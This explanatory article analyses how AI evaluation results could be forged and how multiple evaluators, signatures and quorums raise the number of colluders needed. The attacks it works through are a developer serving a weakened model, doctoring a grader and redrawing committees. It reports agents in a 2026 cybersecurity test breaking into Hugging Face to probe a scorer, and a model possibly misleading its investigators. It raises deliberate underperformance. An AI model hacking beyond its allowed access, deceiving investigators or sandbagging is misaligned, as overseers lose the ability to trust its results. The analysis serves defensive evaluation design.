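# Independent evaluators and external witnesses for AI test results, and how many parties must collude to forge one

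## What a single relay vouches for, and what it could forge

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, by giving it tasks and grading its answers. Developers publish the scores when they release a system, and customers use them to compare products. A system that scores above a set limit on a test of dangerous skills may also need stronger safeguards, or may have to stay off the market. Very few of the people who rely on a score could repeat the test, so they must trust whoever reports it.

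Usually one party is enough to forge an AI test result. A relay is any single party that runs a test, or receives its result, and then signs the record that others rely on. It may be the developer of the AI system under test, which may gain from a false result, or it may be a testing company or a website that collects results. There are two ways to reduce the trust placed in a single relay. Several evaluators can each run the test and sign the score they obtained, with readers accepting a record only when enough of them agree. Alternatively, outside witnesses can sign what a public list of records contained at a given time, without checking whether the contents are true, so that the relay cannot quietly rewrite its history. Either arrangement can raise the collusion threshold, which is the smallest number of parties an attacker must control for a stated attack to succeed, above the threshold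 of one for a lone relay.

The running example is a developer that must test its new system for hazardous capabilities, meaning skills that could help somebody do serious harm. The test has 500 tasks, and the limit is 100 solved (20%). The system solves 155 (31%). The developer wants the record to show 60 (12%), so 95 solved tasks have to become failures somewhere between the machine and the published page. A low score is the good result here, so the temptation is to lower the score instead of raising it. That makes cheating easier, because making a system fail is easier than making it succeed. Seven evaluators are available, and a record counts when at least five of them sign it (a quorum of 5 of 7).

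### The path of one score

Before anyone can run a test, the developer has to grant access to the system, either by handing over the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by opening an endpoint (a network address that accepts questions and returns answers). Everyone who relies on the results has to trust that this is the system the developer will sell and not a weakened copy.

Somebody also wrote the tasks and kept them secret. If the tasks leaked, the developer could train the system on them, which here would mean training it to fail. Somebody chose the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed. Too short a time limit lowers the score without anyone making a false statement. The transcripts come from whichever machine hosted the run. When the system is an agent, which acts over many steps through software tools, some of the evidence may come from the agent itself.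 *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes an interface through which the agent exposes its own output and the tool calls it made.

A grader, which may be a script or another model, marks each transcript as a pass or a fail. Someone adds up the passes and, if there were several runs, picks the one to report. The relay writes and signs the evaluation record, a statement of which system took which test, when, and with what score. Finally, a publisher copies the score onto a page. A reader therefore takes someone's word for at least eight things: the identity of the system, the secrecy of the tasks, the settings, the transcripts, the grading, the choice of run, the record and the published copy. When a developer tests its own system and announces the result, the reader takes the developer's word for all of them.

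### Five tools from cryptography

Cryptography can harden some of these places. The designs in the literature combine a handful of basic tools.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The common SHA-256 function produces a hash of 64 characters. Changing "31%" to "12%" in a long report produces a completely different hash.

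A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The relay signs "System A, 155 of 500", and a reader with the relay's public key confirms that the relay signed exactly those words. The *Digital Signatures* page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists only two assurances, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds a consequence, non-repudiation, which means that a recipient can show the signature to a third party and the signer cannot easily disown it.

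A commitment is a published hash that fixes a value without revealing it. For example, an evaluator hashes "155 solved" together with a long random string, publishes the hash, and discloses the result and the string a week later. Without the string, anyone could hash all 501 possible results, from 0 to 500, and see which one matches the published hash.

In a commit-reveal procedure, all parties publish commitments to their answers before anyone reveals an answer. The seven evaluators commit on Monday and reveal on Tuesday, so none can wait for a colleague's number and copy it.

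A hash chain is a list in which every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes the third entry from 31% to 12%, the hash stored in the fourth no longer matches. NIST's *Hash chain* definition gives this mismatch as the reason to treat the structure as evidence of tampering. But whoever owns the whole chain can also recompute all the later hashes, so the evidence is only as reliable as an outsider's copy of the latest hash.

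### Four claims in one record

The developer would like to see the record "System A solved 60 of 500 tasks on 3 March." A reader who accepts it as the test result accepts four claims, and a relay can falsify each one separately.

| Claim | How a relay could falsify it | What the relay's signature contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The run took place | It writes "60 of 500" without running anything | A name to blame |
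| The score is what the run produced | It runs the test, counts 155 and writes 60 | Protection against changes after signing, none against a false entry before |
| The record existed at the stated time | It signs in June and writes "3 March" | Nothing, because the date is part of the text that the relay composed |
| No other runs were hidden | It runs the test six times and signs the lowest score | Nothing, because a signature covers only the record that bears it |

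So a signature establishes none of the four. This is perhaps surprising for the date, since a signed and dated document looks like proof of its date. Barker (2009) explains in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless the reader has some other reason to trust its accuracy. Barker's remedy is to use a separate timestamp authority. NIST (2025) has since withdrawn the document, but the observation does not depend on its status.

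A single relay can forge records at will, meaning it can get false ones accepted. It can also equivocate by showing a regulator a record of 31% and the public a record of 12%, each with a valid signature. Because of non-repudiation, the two signatures together prove that the relay equivocated, but only if the regulator and the public compare records. The relay can also block a record by refusing to sign it. Anyone who steals the relay's key can forge records too, including ones dated before the theft.

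### K-Veritas: a signature on a run that the signer never receives

A natural response is to take the signing key away from the party with something to gain. Keita and Homan (2026) propose this for scientific papers in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. They want every reported number to come with a record that ties it to a computation that actually ran, in a form the author cannot later alter or deny. Their system, K-Veritas, is working software with a public registry of 43 records. A paper's author corresponds to the developer in the running example, and Keita and Homan include agent evaluations among the intended uses.

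The author types "kveritas run" in front of the usual command. The observer, a program on the author's machine, wraps the computation. It copies what the script prints, extracts the metrics from that text, hashes the source files before and after the run, and samples processor, memory, graphics-card and disk activity once a second. When the run ends, the observer computes one SHA-256 hash (a "digest") over the whole session and sends the 64-character digest to a remote attestation service. The service signs it with a key the author never holds and sends back the signature. The service never receives the metrics, the transcripts or the data.

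Keita and Homan also state formally what the scheme should guarantee. Let *R* be the record of the execution that the observer witnessed, and let *R\** and σ\* be a record and signature that an attacker presents. The requirement is

Pr[ Verify(*R\**, σ\*) = 1 and *R\** ≠ *R* ] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash,

where the two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two inputs with the same hash. Both are practically zero. They gloss this as saying that a false record can pass only if somebody breaks the signature scheme or the hash function.

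The gloss overstates what the inequality guarantees. The inequality compares what the attacker presents with what the observer recorded, and the observer runs on the author's machine. If a doctored operating system feeds the observer invented readings, *R* is itself false. The attacker can then present it unchanged, so *R\** equals *R* and the inequality still holds. Keita and Homan restrict the requirement to a "covered class" of adversaries and acknowledge that a software observer cannot stop an attacker who controls the operating system or the firmware. They claim that K-Veritas would make fabrication harder, because it would take real computation or a compromised machine, whereas now it takes a text editor.

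Requiring real computation would not stop the developer in the example, because it has to run the system anyway. It could run the true test on the true system with the observer switched on, and have the grading script print 60 where it counted 155. All the hardware readings would be genuine. The sealed bundle contains the source files, so a careful reader might find the line that changes the result. But K-Veritas allows authors to withhold files and include only their hashes, and one record in the registry withholds four source files. Extensive withholding would be normal for a test whose tasks are themselves dangerous information.

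K-Veritas is better than a bare signature at revealing hidden runs. Every run under the observer, including failed and interrupted ones, leaves a trace at the service when it ends, and the final record includes the number of these runs. Runs that the author performs without the observer leave no trace.

Another record in the registry has a valid signature but little evidence behind it. It covers an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds, with 0.0 seconds of processor time and no graphics-card use recorded. The report includes a note that there is too little telemetry to judge whether the readings belong to one computation. Keita and Homan fairly present this disclosure as a virtue, but a reader who checks only the signature will not see it.

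Keita and Homan propose replacing the central service with a federation of several independent services. This is their long-term answer to the central service's power and part of their answer to the theft of its key. Suppose seven services each hold their own key and readers require five signatures. A thief with one key would need four more to forge anything, so the collusion threshold for theft rises from one to five.

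Suppose the developer now sends all seven services the digest of a false record that reads 12%. Each service signs the digest as designed, so the record comes back with seven valid signatures even though no service has colluded. The developer still needs no accomplice for a false run, and seventy services would not change that, because none of them has any information that could reveal the lie. They resemble witnesses more than evaluators. A false run becomes harder only if the signers run the test themselves.

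### PeerBench: many evaluators, one server

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes PeerBench, a prototype that treats the testing of AI systems like a supervised school examination. Its "validators" are evaluators in the sense used here, except that each also writes its own secret test. They register with verified identities and deposit money they can lose for misconduct. A round takes about a month.

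The validator drafts its tasks and scoring rules, then publishes a commitment to them along with the subject area, so it cannot swap out tasks after seeing how a favoured system did. Next it runs every registered model on the tasks, stores the answers and publishes commitments to those too. It scores the answers that a program can score, and may announce a preliminary result. Some of the tasks are then selected using a public randomness beacon, a service that issues unpredictable numbers on a schedule, and the validator must disclose these tasks with the models' answers. The other validators check the disclosures against the earlier commitments and run the same tasks again. A large mismatch leads to an investigation.

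At the end of the round the validators publish everything and retire the tests. They vote on the scores that need human preference, and they rate the quality of one another's tests. A model's final score is its average over all the tests, weighted by those ratings. Reputations go up or down, and a validator whose reputation falls too low loses its place and its deposit.

With this commit-reveal scheme, a random audit can catch falsified answers. If one evaluator ran the 500 tasks and falsified 95 answers, and the beacon picked 20 tasks to audit (an assumed figure, since Wohnig and colleagues leave the number open), the chance that all 20 would fall among the 405 honest answers is 405/500 × 404/499 × … × 386/481, or about 1.3%. However, the audit exposes a falsified answer only if a second run clearly contradicts it, and even two honest runs will not match exactly.

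Two single points of trust remain. The more visible is the coordination server, which authenticates uploads, schedules the reviews, updates the reputations and publishes the leaderboard. Wohnig and colleagues describe it as neutral, and they present central, automatic computation of scores as a safeguard against selective reporting by developers. It may well be, but a dishonest operator could simply publish 12%. Once the validators have released their data, anyone can redo the average and expose the operator, which is far more protection than a lone relay offers. But someone has to do the check, and most readers will look only at the leaderboard. The operator could also reject an honest validator's upload, or show different leaderboards to different visitors. Wohnig and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to combine the validators' scores in a way that resists collusion.

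The other is easier to miss. Their statement of principles calls for a sealed test environment, identical for all models, but in the prototype the model providers run the endpoints, so every validator questions a machine that belongs to the developer. On an ordinary leaderboard, the developer would be tempted to put a stronger system than its product behind that address. In the hazardous-capability test, it would put a weaker one there, and all seven evaluators would measure 12% and sign that result in good faith. The attack succeeds without any corrupt evaluator. Any count of colluders, however high, assumes that the evaluators tested the right system.

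### Who might attack

The developer has the most obvious motive to forge a result, but others might do it too. The relay's owner or an employee might sell a signature, an outsider might steal a key, and evaluators might collude for money or future contracts. Wohnig and colleagues also warn that benchmark authors may collude with model makers and tailor the tasks to particular models.

The tested agent could also tamper with a result. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research non-profit METR investigated the incident, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how the scorer worked. Such an attacker needs no human accomplice, and evaluators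 who use the same scorer share its weakness. An agent might also influence the investigation after the run. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved in the hacks to read through the evidence, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Those agents were trying to pass, but in a hazardous-capability test the worry would be an agent that fails on purpose, which is even harder to notice.

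### Authentic records of doubtful scores

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examines how many recorded passes deserve belief when nobody attacks and every record of the grader's award is accurate. It covers five AI agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that scripts grade against experts' reference answers, and applies four checks to each recorded pass. The first reruns the benchmark's own grader on the saved output to see whether the verdict is the same. The second tests whether the answer can be traced to a computation the agent performed or an input it read. The third compares the agent's closing report with what happened. The fourth has the agent do the task five more times to see whether the score stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

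On Agents' Last Exam, 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, 76 of 180 (42.2%) did. Most of the Agents' Last Exam passes that failed had answers that the grader did not confirm or that had no visible computation behind them. On Terminal-Bench the main problem was instability, and 68 of the 180 passes changed band over five runs.

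Some of this is due to the audit's strictness. It also rejects a pass if nobody can rerun its grader offline, and excluding those cases raises the share on Agents' Last Exam to 25.7%. Two of the checks rely on votes from a model acting as judge, which a sceptic may want to discount. But only 34 of the 84 passes, and 90 of the 180, survive the two checks that involve no judge in the final verdict. The audit can also be too lenient. When Sediqin and colleagues planted the correct answer in runs that had passed the tracing check, and let executed code write it, the check flagged 2 of 45 cases.

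The cryptographic tools would not have caught any of this. A relay could have signed all 84 passes honestly, with correct dates and no hidden runs, and 65 of them would still have failed the audit. The instability is also a problem for any scheme that counts agreeing signatures. In a larger set of repeats, one of the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time. Seven honest evaluators who each ran the hazardous-capability test once on such a system should not expect to report the same number.

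## How many evaluators must collude under each agreement rule

Under a k-of-n rule, a record is valid when at least k of the n evaluators on a fixed list have signed it. The running example uses 5 of 7. Honest evaluators who test the same system may well get different scores, but that problem is separate from collusion, so we assume for now that they all get the same score. An honest evaluator signs only the score it obtained, and only one record per test. A colluder signs any records the attacker wants, including several for the same test, or refuses to sign.

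### Three attacks on the same quorum

To forge a result of 12% when every honest evaluator has measured 31%, the developer needs k signatures on the false figure. No honest evaluator will sign it, so all k signatures must come from colluders. The collusion threshold for forging is therefore k, which is five in the example.

Blocking a record takes fewer people. If c evaluators refuse to sign, n − c signatures remain, and the record fails when n − c is less than k. The smallest such c is n − k + 1, so three of seven evaluators can block a record that needs five signatures. A developer would like a blocked record if it can keep selling its system while the result is pending.

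To equivocate, the developer needs two valid records, one of 31% and one of 12%, which require 2k signatures in total. An honest evaluator signs at most one of them, while a colluder can sign both, so n evaluators with c colluders supply at most (n − c) + 2c = n + c signatures. The attack therefore requires n + c ≥ 2k, so at least 2k − n evaluators must collude, which is again three in the example.

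Some of the four honest evaluators would sign the 12% record if the developer ran the endpoint and served the real system to two of them and a weakened copy to the other two. The first two would then sign the 31% record and the other two the 12% record. The three colluders would sign both, giving each record five valid signatures.

| Quorum | Colluders needed to forge (k) | To equivocate (2k − n) | To block (n − k + 1) |
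|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Raising k by one means that forging takes one more colluder, equivocation takes two more, and blocking takes one fewer, so no k is best against all three attacks. Under a simple majority (4 of 7), a single evaluator who signs twice can equivocate. Under unanimity, any one evaluator can block a record, even unintentionally, as in a power outage. At 3 of 7, the formula for equivocation gives a negative number because two separate groups of honest evaluators can each complete a record without any colluder.

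The right k depends on who gains from a missing record. If the developer may not release its system without a record, blocking one only hurts the developer, so a regulator can set a high k. The main risk is then that a competitor pays an evaluator to delay the release.

The equivocation threshold assumes that honest evaluators sign once per test, so every test needs a unique identifier in the record. Otherwise the developer could order the same test under two names, supply the real system for one and the weakened system for the other, and collect honest signatures on both results. An evaluator also counts as a colluder here if it restores its computers from an old backup and loses track of what it has signed, or if someone steals its key.

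### Why the answer is sometimes 2f + 1 and sometimes 3f + 1

A designer usually starts from the other end, with a number f of colluders to withstand, and asks how many evaluators that takes.

If all readers see the same records, for example because there is one public list and only the first record for each test counts, equivocation is impossible. The quorum k must then be at least f + 1 to prevent forging. To prevent blocking, the n − f honest evaluators must be able to fill the quorum alone, so k can be at most n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n − f ≥ f + 1, that is, n ≥ 2f + 1. For example, seven evaluators with a quorum of four withstand three colluders.

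If readers may see different records, f colluders must also be unable to equivocate, so 2k − n ≥ f + 1. The largest quorum they cannot block is k = n − f. Substituting this gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. Seven evaluators now withstand only two colluders, with a quorum of five, and withstanding three takes ten evaluators. A trustworthy common list reduces the number of evaluators needed by f, a considerable saving when each must run an expensive test.

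### The classical theorems and their assumptions

Both numbers appear in research on Byzantine agreement, the problem of getting honest computers to agree on an answer while others send false messages. A computer with a "Byzantine" fault may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different computers. The theorems make different assumptions about signatures and message timing, and people often quote the numbers without these assumptions.

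*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) considers n processors, of which at most f are faulty. Each has a private value, such as a sensor reading, and they exchange one-to-one messages. At the end, all the honest processors should hold the same list of n values, and the entry for each honest processor should be its true value. They can then all apply the same rule to the list, such as taking the median. In the running example, the private values would be the seven scores.

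Without signatures, n processors can reach agreement despite f faulty ones if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1. The result assumes that messages arrive reliably and with negligible delay, and that the receiver always knows who sent them. Tolerating one faulty processor therefore takes four processors in total, though people had generally assumed that three were enough, according to Microsoft Research's page on the paper.

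With four processors and one liar, two rounds of messages are enough. Each processor sends its own value to the others in the first round and passes on what it heard in the second. It then has three reports of every other processor's value, and records the value that at least two of them share, or a blank if no two agree. If the value belongs to an honest processor, at least two of the reports are true, so the honest processors record the true value. If it belongs to the liar, the other three are honest and pass on exactly what it told them, so they all record the same thing.

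For the general case, Pease and colleagues let a processor accept a value when a set of more than (n + f)/2 processors consistently backs it. Any two such sets share more than f members, so at least one shared member is honest, and an honest processor does not back two values. The equivocation threshold is derived by the same argument. With seven processors and two liars, the set must contain at least five processors.

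*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recasts the problem as a commander sending an order to lieutenants, when any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. Its argument for why three parties cannot cope with one traitor also applies easily to test results. For example, a relay might tell a regulator that the score was 31%, while a newspaper tells the regulator that it heard 12% from the relay. If nothing is signed, the regulator cannot tell whether the relay gave out two scores or the newspaper made one up.

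If the relay has to sign its messages, the newspaper can show the regulator the signed 12%, and the regulator knows who lied. Lamport and colleagues prove that signatures make agreement possible with any number of traitors. They assume that every message arrives, the receiver knows who sent it, everyone can notice when an expected message is missing, and nobody can forge an honest party's signature.

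"The Byzantine Generals Problem" shows that, without signatures, approximate agreement is just as hard to reach as exact agreement. Generals who only need to attack within ten minutes of one another still need more than two thirds of their number to be loyal. The same limit applies to evaluators who exchange unsigned results, even though a regulator hardly cares whether a score is 31% or 30%.

A majority vote among redundant computers is reliable only if all the working computers start from the same input, and a faulty input device can give them different ones. In the hazardous-capability test, the developer's endpoint acts as the input device, so the developer could serve different systems to different evaluators. The evaluators can prevent this by first agreeing on the hash of the weights they received, but they could still all have the same weakened copy.

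The theorem allows any number of liars because it only concerns getting every honest party to the same list of values. If four of the seven values on that list are lies, every honest party will compute the same false median. A vote over the list is safe only if the honest parties are in the majority, which takes 2f + 1 parties if f of them lie. The theorem is therefore consistent with the Microsoft Research page, which gives 2f + 1 as the number of processors that suffice with digital signatures.

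#### What signatures buy when messages arrive on time

In Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for signed messages, the sender signs a value and sends it to everybody. Anyone who receives a value for the first time adds a signature and forwards it, and a value that arrives in round r must carry r different signatures. With at most f liars, a value that first arrives in round f + 1 has f + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is honest and must already have sent the value to everybody. A liar therefore can't give a contradictory value to only one honest party in the last round. If an honest party ends up with two values from the same sender, so do all the other honest parties, and they can all discard both.

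Dolev and Strong (1983), in *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement*, made this practical by reducing the number of messages from exponential to proportional to n times f. They also proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, whatever the messages contain. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, the protocol tolerates any number of liars smaller than n, provided that the parties proceed in lock-step rounds and all know one another's public keys.

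Lock-step rounds are a safer assumption for evaluators than for a payment network, because evaluators can use long rounds. If a round lasts a day, guarding against two colluders takes three days, which is short compared with a test that may take weeks. When f is large, randomised protocols can be quicker. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* presents protocols for 2f + 1 parties that finish in an expected 10 rounds if the attacker chooses the colluders in advance, and 16 if the attacker can choose them while the protocol runs.

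However, the guarantee covers only those who took part in the rounds. Someone who looks up the score a year later has to ask them what they agreed on, and can rely on the answer only if most of them are honest.

#### What changes when messages may be late

Both the 5-of-7 rule and signed agreement use signatures, but the 5-of-7 rule withstands only two colluders, while signed agreement withstands any number. This is because a reader under the 5-of-7 rule accepts a record as soon as it has five signatures, without waiting to learn whether someone else has received a contradictory one.

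Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer analysed this situation in 1988 in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. In their model, messages eventually arrive within some time limit, but the parties either do not know the limit or do not know when it starts to hold. Agreement then takes 3f + 1 parties even with signatures, for the same reason as in the derivation above. Nobody can safely wait for more than n − f answers, because the other f parties may be colluders who will never reply. If those f are instead honest but slow, all f colluders may be among the parties who answered. Any two groups of n − f must therefore overlap in more than f members.

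*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, a 1999 paper by Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov, describes a working system built on this basis. It uses 3f + 1 machines and quorums of 2f + 1, so seven machines again mean a quorum of five. Delays can stop the honest machines from reaching a result, but cannot make them reach two different results. A client of the system needs only f + 1 matching replies, which is three out of seven. At least one of the three comes from an honest machine, and honest machines reply only after a quorum has agreed. A regulator could likewise accept f + 1 matching results, provided that the evaluators had first agreed among themselves.

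Dahlia Malkhi and Michael Reiter generalised the overlap argument in their work on Byzantine quorum systems. If five of the seven evaluators store a finished record and a reader later asks any five, the two groups share at least three members. If two of these are colluders, one honest evaluator can still produce the record. That is enough if the record bears signatures the reader can check, because the colluders cannot forge a conflicting one. If the record is unsigned, the two colluders can outvote the honest evaluator. For unsigned data the overlap must therefore contain at least 2f + 1 parties, which raises the total to 4f + 1, or nine evaluators for two colluders.

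### Committees drawn at random

Adding evaluators raises the number who must collude, but each evaluator has to run the test. In a pool of 100 with a quorum of 67, forging would take 67 colluders, and equivocation and blocking would take 34 each, so 30 colluders could do none of these. Each record would also require at least 67 runs. Many designs therefore draw a small committee from the pool for each test, assuming that its share of colluders will be close to the pool's.

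Seven evaluators drawn from that pool, with 30 corrupt members and a quorum of five, usually do. The chance that a committee contains at least five colluders is

[C(30,5) × C(70,2) + C(30,6) × C(70,1) + C(30,7)] / C(100,7) = 387,752,040 / 16,007,560,800 ≈ 2.4%,

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. So about one test in 41 falls entirely into the attacker's hands, although the same attacker could never forge a record in the full pool. The other attacks are much likelier to succeed. Three colluders are enough to equivocate or block, and about 35% of committees contain at least three.

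When a committee fails to agree, the organiser can draw another. The honest members can fill a quorum of five in about 65.0% of draws, the colluders in 2.4%, and neither side in the remaining 32.6%. Redrawing until a committee reaches a quorum ends the deadlocks but raises the risk of forgery from 2.4% to 2.4 / (65.0 + 2.4), or about 3.6%.

The risk is far greater if the attacker can decide when to redraw the committee. A developer that can see a committee, cancel it, and draw again without penalty will keep redrawing until it gets one with enough colluders. If each draw has a 2.42% chance of producing a committee with five colluders, the chance of getting at least one such committee in thirty draws is 1 − (1 − 0.0242)^30, or about 52%.

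Larger committees help against this. With 21 evaluators and a quorum of 15, the chance of a forging quorum falls to about one in 92,000 per draw, and over thirty draws it is still only 0.03%. But the honest members now fill the quorum in just 55% of draws. They make up 70% of the pool, while 15 of 21 is slightly more than 71%, so a larger committee that mirrors the pool will tend to have slightly too few honest members to fill the quorum. A designer who wants large committees has to set the quorum below the expected honest share of the pool.

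### A proposal that redraws until two thirds agree

*A Proof of Useful Work for Artificial Intelligence on the Blockchain* (Lihu, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a design for training AI models on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A client pays for a model, "miners" train candidates, and a randomly selected group of evaluators tests them on data the client withheld. The evaluators send the client the best model and divide the fee. At least two thirds of them must produce identical reports. Otherwise, the network draws new evaluators until a group reaches that threshold.

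The evaluators submit their reports by commit-reveal, using encryption instead of a hash. Requiring identical reports is reasonable when evaluators run a finished model on a fixed dataset, but identical reports would be much harder to get from an agent that behaves differently on every run.

Lihu and colleagues assume that most participants are honest. That is enough to protect a vote of the whole pool, but too weak for small random committees. If 49 of the 100 evaluators in the pool were corrupt, a committee of seven would contain at least five colluders about 20% of the time. Redrawing committees until five members agreed would produce a forged result about 46% of the time.

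Their other quorums have the same weakness. Every 1,024 blocks, 12 randomly chosen validators vote on a checkpoint, and at least nine must approve it. Nobody may then alter the ledger before that point. Under this 9-of-12 rule, nine colluders can forge, six can equivocate and four can block. If 49% of a large pool were corrupt, about 92% of draws would contain at least four colluders, enough to block. The "supervisors" who log the training messages sign jointly by a two-thirds rule. A task can start with only three of them, so two signatures are enough and a single colluder can equivocate. The blockchain provides some protection here, because the supervisors publish their joint decisions on a ledger that everybody reads.

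Discardable draws could also arise by accident in this design. A client may revoke a task that has not started and get its money back. The network selects participants using the hash of the block that contains the task and each participant's secret key, so participants can tell whether they were selected as soon as the block appears. It selects evaluators by a similar method. If their draw uses the same block, colluding evaluators could immediately tell the client whether enough of them had been chosen. If too few had been, the client could revoke the task and submit it again. Limiting each test to one draw, or publishing the number of draws, would close this gap.

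### TRUST, and what its theorem bounds

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate system of random committees. It mainly checks reasoning traces, the written steps a model produces on the way to an answer. Software splits a trace into segments, and a committee votes on each segment. The committee may consist of computer programs (for arithmetic and code), language models, or human experts. Its members are "auditors" who judge a transcript, rather than evaluators who run the test themselves.

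In a version for leaderboards, however, several independent machines run the test questions on a model whose hash the developer registered beforehand. This improves on letting the developer run the endpoint.

An auditor's chance of selection is proportional to its stake, the amount of money it has deposited. The auditors vote by commit-reveal, and a segment passes if the votes in favour carry at least 66% of the committee's stake. If seven members have equal stakes, five must vote in favour. With unequal stakes, fewer may be enough, and a member holding 70% of the committee's stake can pass a forged segment alone. Huang and colleagues mention caps on stakes, but their formula for a committee's reliability uses the number of seats and doesn't account for differences in stake.

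According to the abstract, the voting mechanism "guarantees correctness under 30% adversarial participation". The main theorem states that honest auditors profit and malicious ones lose money, and it bounds the probability that a valid trace fails the audit. That bound covers blocking and honest mistakes. The theorem does not bound the probability that a false trace passes, which is the error that matters for forged results.

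The same model gives the missing figure. Huang and colleagues assume that an honest human auditor errs 30% of the time and that at most 10% of the human auditors are corrupt and always vote wrongly. With 10% corrupt, the auditor in a given seat votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. In their example of five seats with a quorum of four, a valid segment passes with probability 5 × 0.63^4 × 0.37 + 0.63^5, or about 0.39. They report 0.847, but their formula does not give that value. If honest auditors err equally often on false segments, the model gives the following results.

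| Corrupt human auditors | Valid segment passes | False segment passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 39.1% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 17.5% | 20.0% |

At the 30% figure given in the abstract, a committee of human experts would pass false segments more often than valid ones. A larger committee would not help, because each member would be right only 49% of the time.

This does not contradict the theorem, which holds only when the expected weight of passing segments exceeds a set share of the total by a sufficient margin. Huang and colleagues recommend a share between 55% and 75%. A trace judged only by such human committees would not meet this condition, but a typical trace might, because Huang and colleagues expect humans to judge only 5 to 10% of the material. Programs and language models judge the rest, and the analysis sets their chance of corruption to zero.

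The analysis depends mostly on this zero, which is hard to defend. In TRUST, an operator deposits money, runs the model and submits its vote, so the operator can submit "pass" whatever the model concluded, even if the model itself has no motive to lie. The analysis also treats the auditors' errors as independent, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that several language models may make similar mistakes.

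Finally, the analysis assumes that nobody corrupts auditors during a session, which matters a great deal for random committees. The 2.4% in the earlier example is the chance that a draw favours an attacker who recruited 30 colluders in advance. An attacker who can see the draw before the vote needs neither the 30 colluders nor a favourable draw. In TRUST's published contract code, the function that assigns auditors to a segment runs before they vote and takes a list of their addresses. Anyone could read that list on a public blockchain. With a committee of seven auditors holding equal stakes, the attacker would then have to win over five of them while the vote was still open.

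## Reaching agreement when honest evaluators get different scores

A quorum rule that counts only identical records would almost never accept an honest result. Suppose each of the seven evaluators draws its own 500 tasks at random from a large bank, and the system can solve 31% of the bank. The number of solved tasks has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of √(500 × 0.31 × 0.69), or about 10 tasks. Two evaluators would report the same number about 2.7% of the time, and five of the seven would do so in about one test out of 50,000. Colluders can match by agreeing on a score beforehand. So a quorum has to allow some difference between honest scores, which an attacker can exploit.

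### Why honest scores differ

Giving every evaluator the same 500 tasks removes score differences caused by task selection, but the model's answers still vary. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking at random from the likely candidates. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

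Two honest evaluators who give the same model the same prompt often get different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add up the numbers for each request. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

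An evaluator's results therefore depend partly on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time, and only changing the batch size altered it. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common explanation that results vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

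Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary by a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. With software that makes the calculation independent of batch size, all the outputs matched, with about 34% overhead. Evaluators who hold the weights could use such software, but they would also need to use the same hardware and software versions. Evaluators who must use the developer's endpoint depend on the developer to install it.

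Different wording matters only if it changes the grade, but with agents it often does. *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describes tests that government AI safety institutes from several countries ran together. In the cybersecurity part, two models had ten attempts at each of 79 hacking exercises. One model solved 45 exercises (57%) in some attempts but not in others, and the other model had such mixed results on 39 (49%). A higher temperature lowered one model's success rate but not the other's, while changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect on either. Evaluators may not need to match every setting, but they can't easily tell in advance which ones matter. Newer models may be more consistent, since the exercise was already under way by July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint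 testing exercise* (2025).

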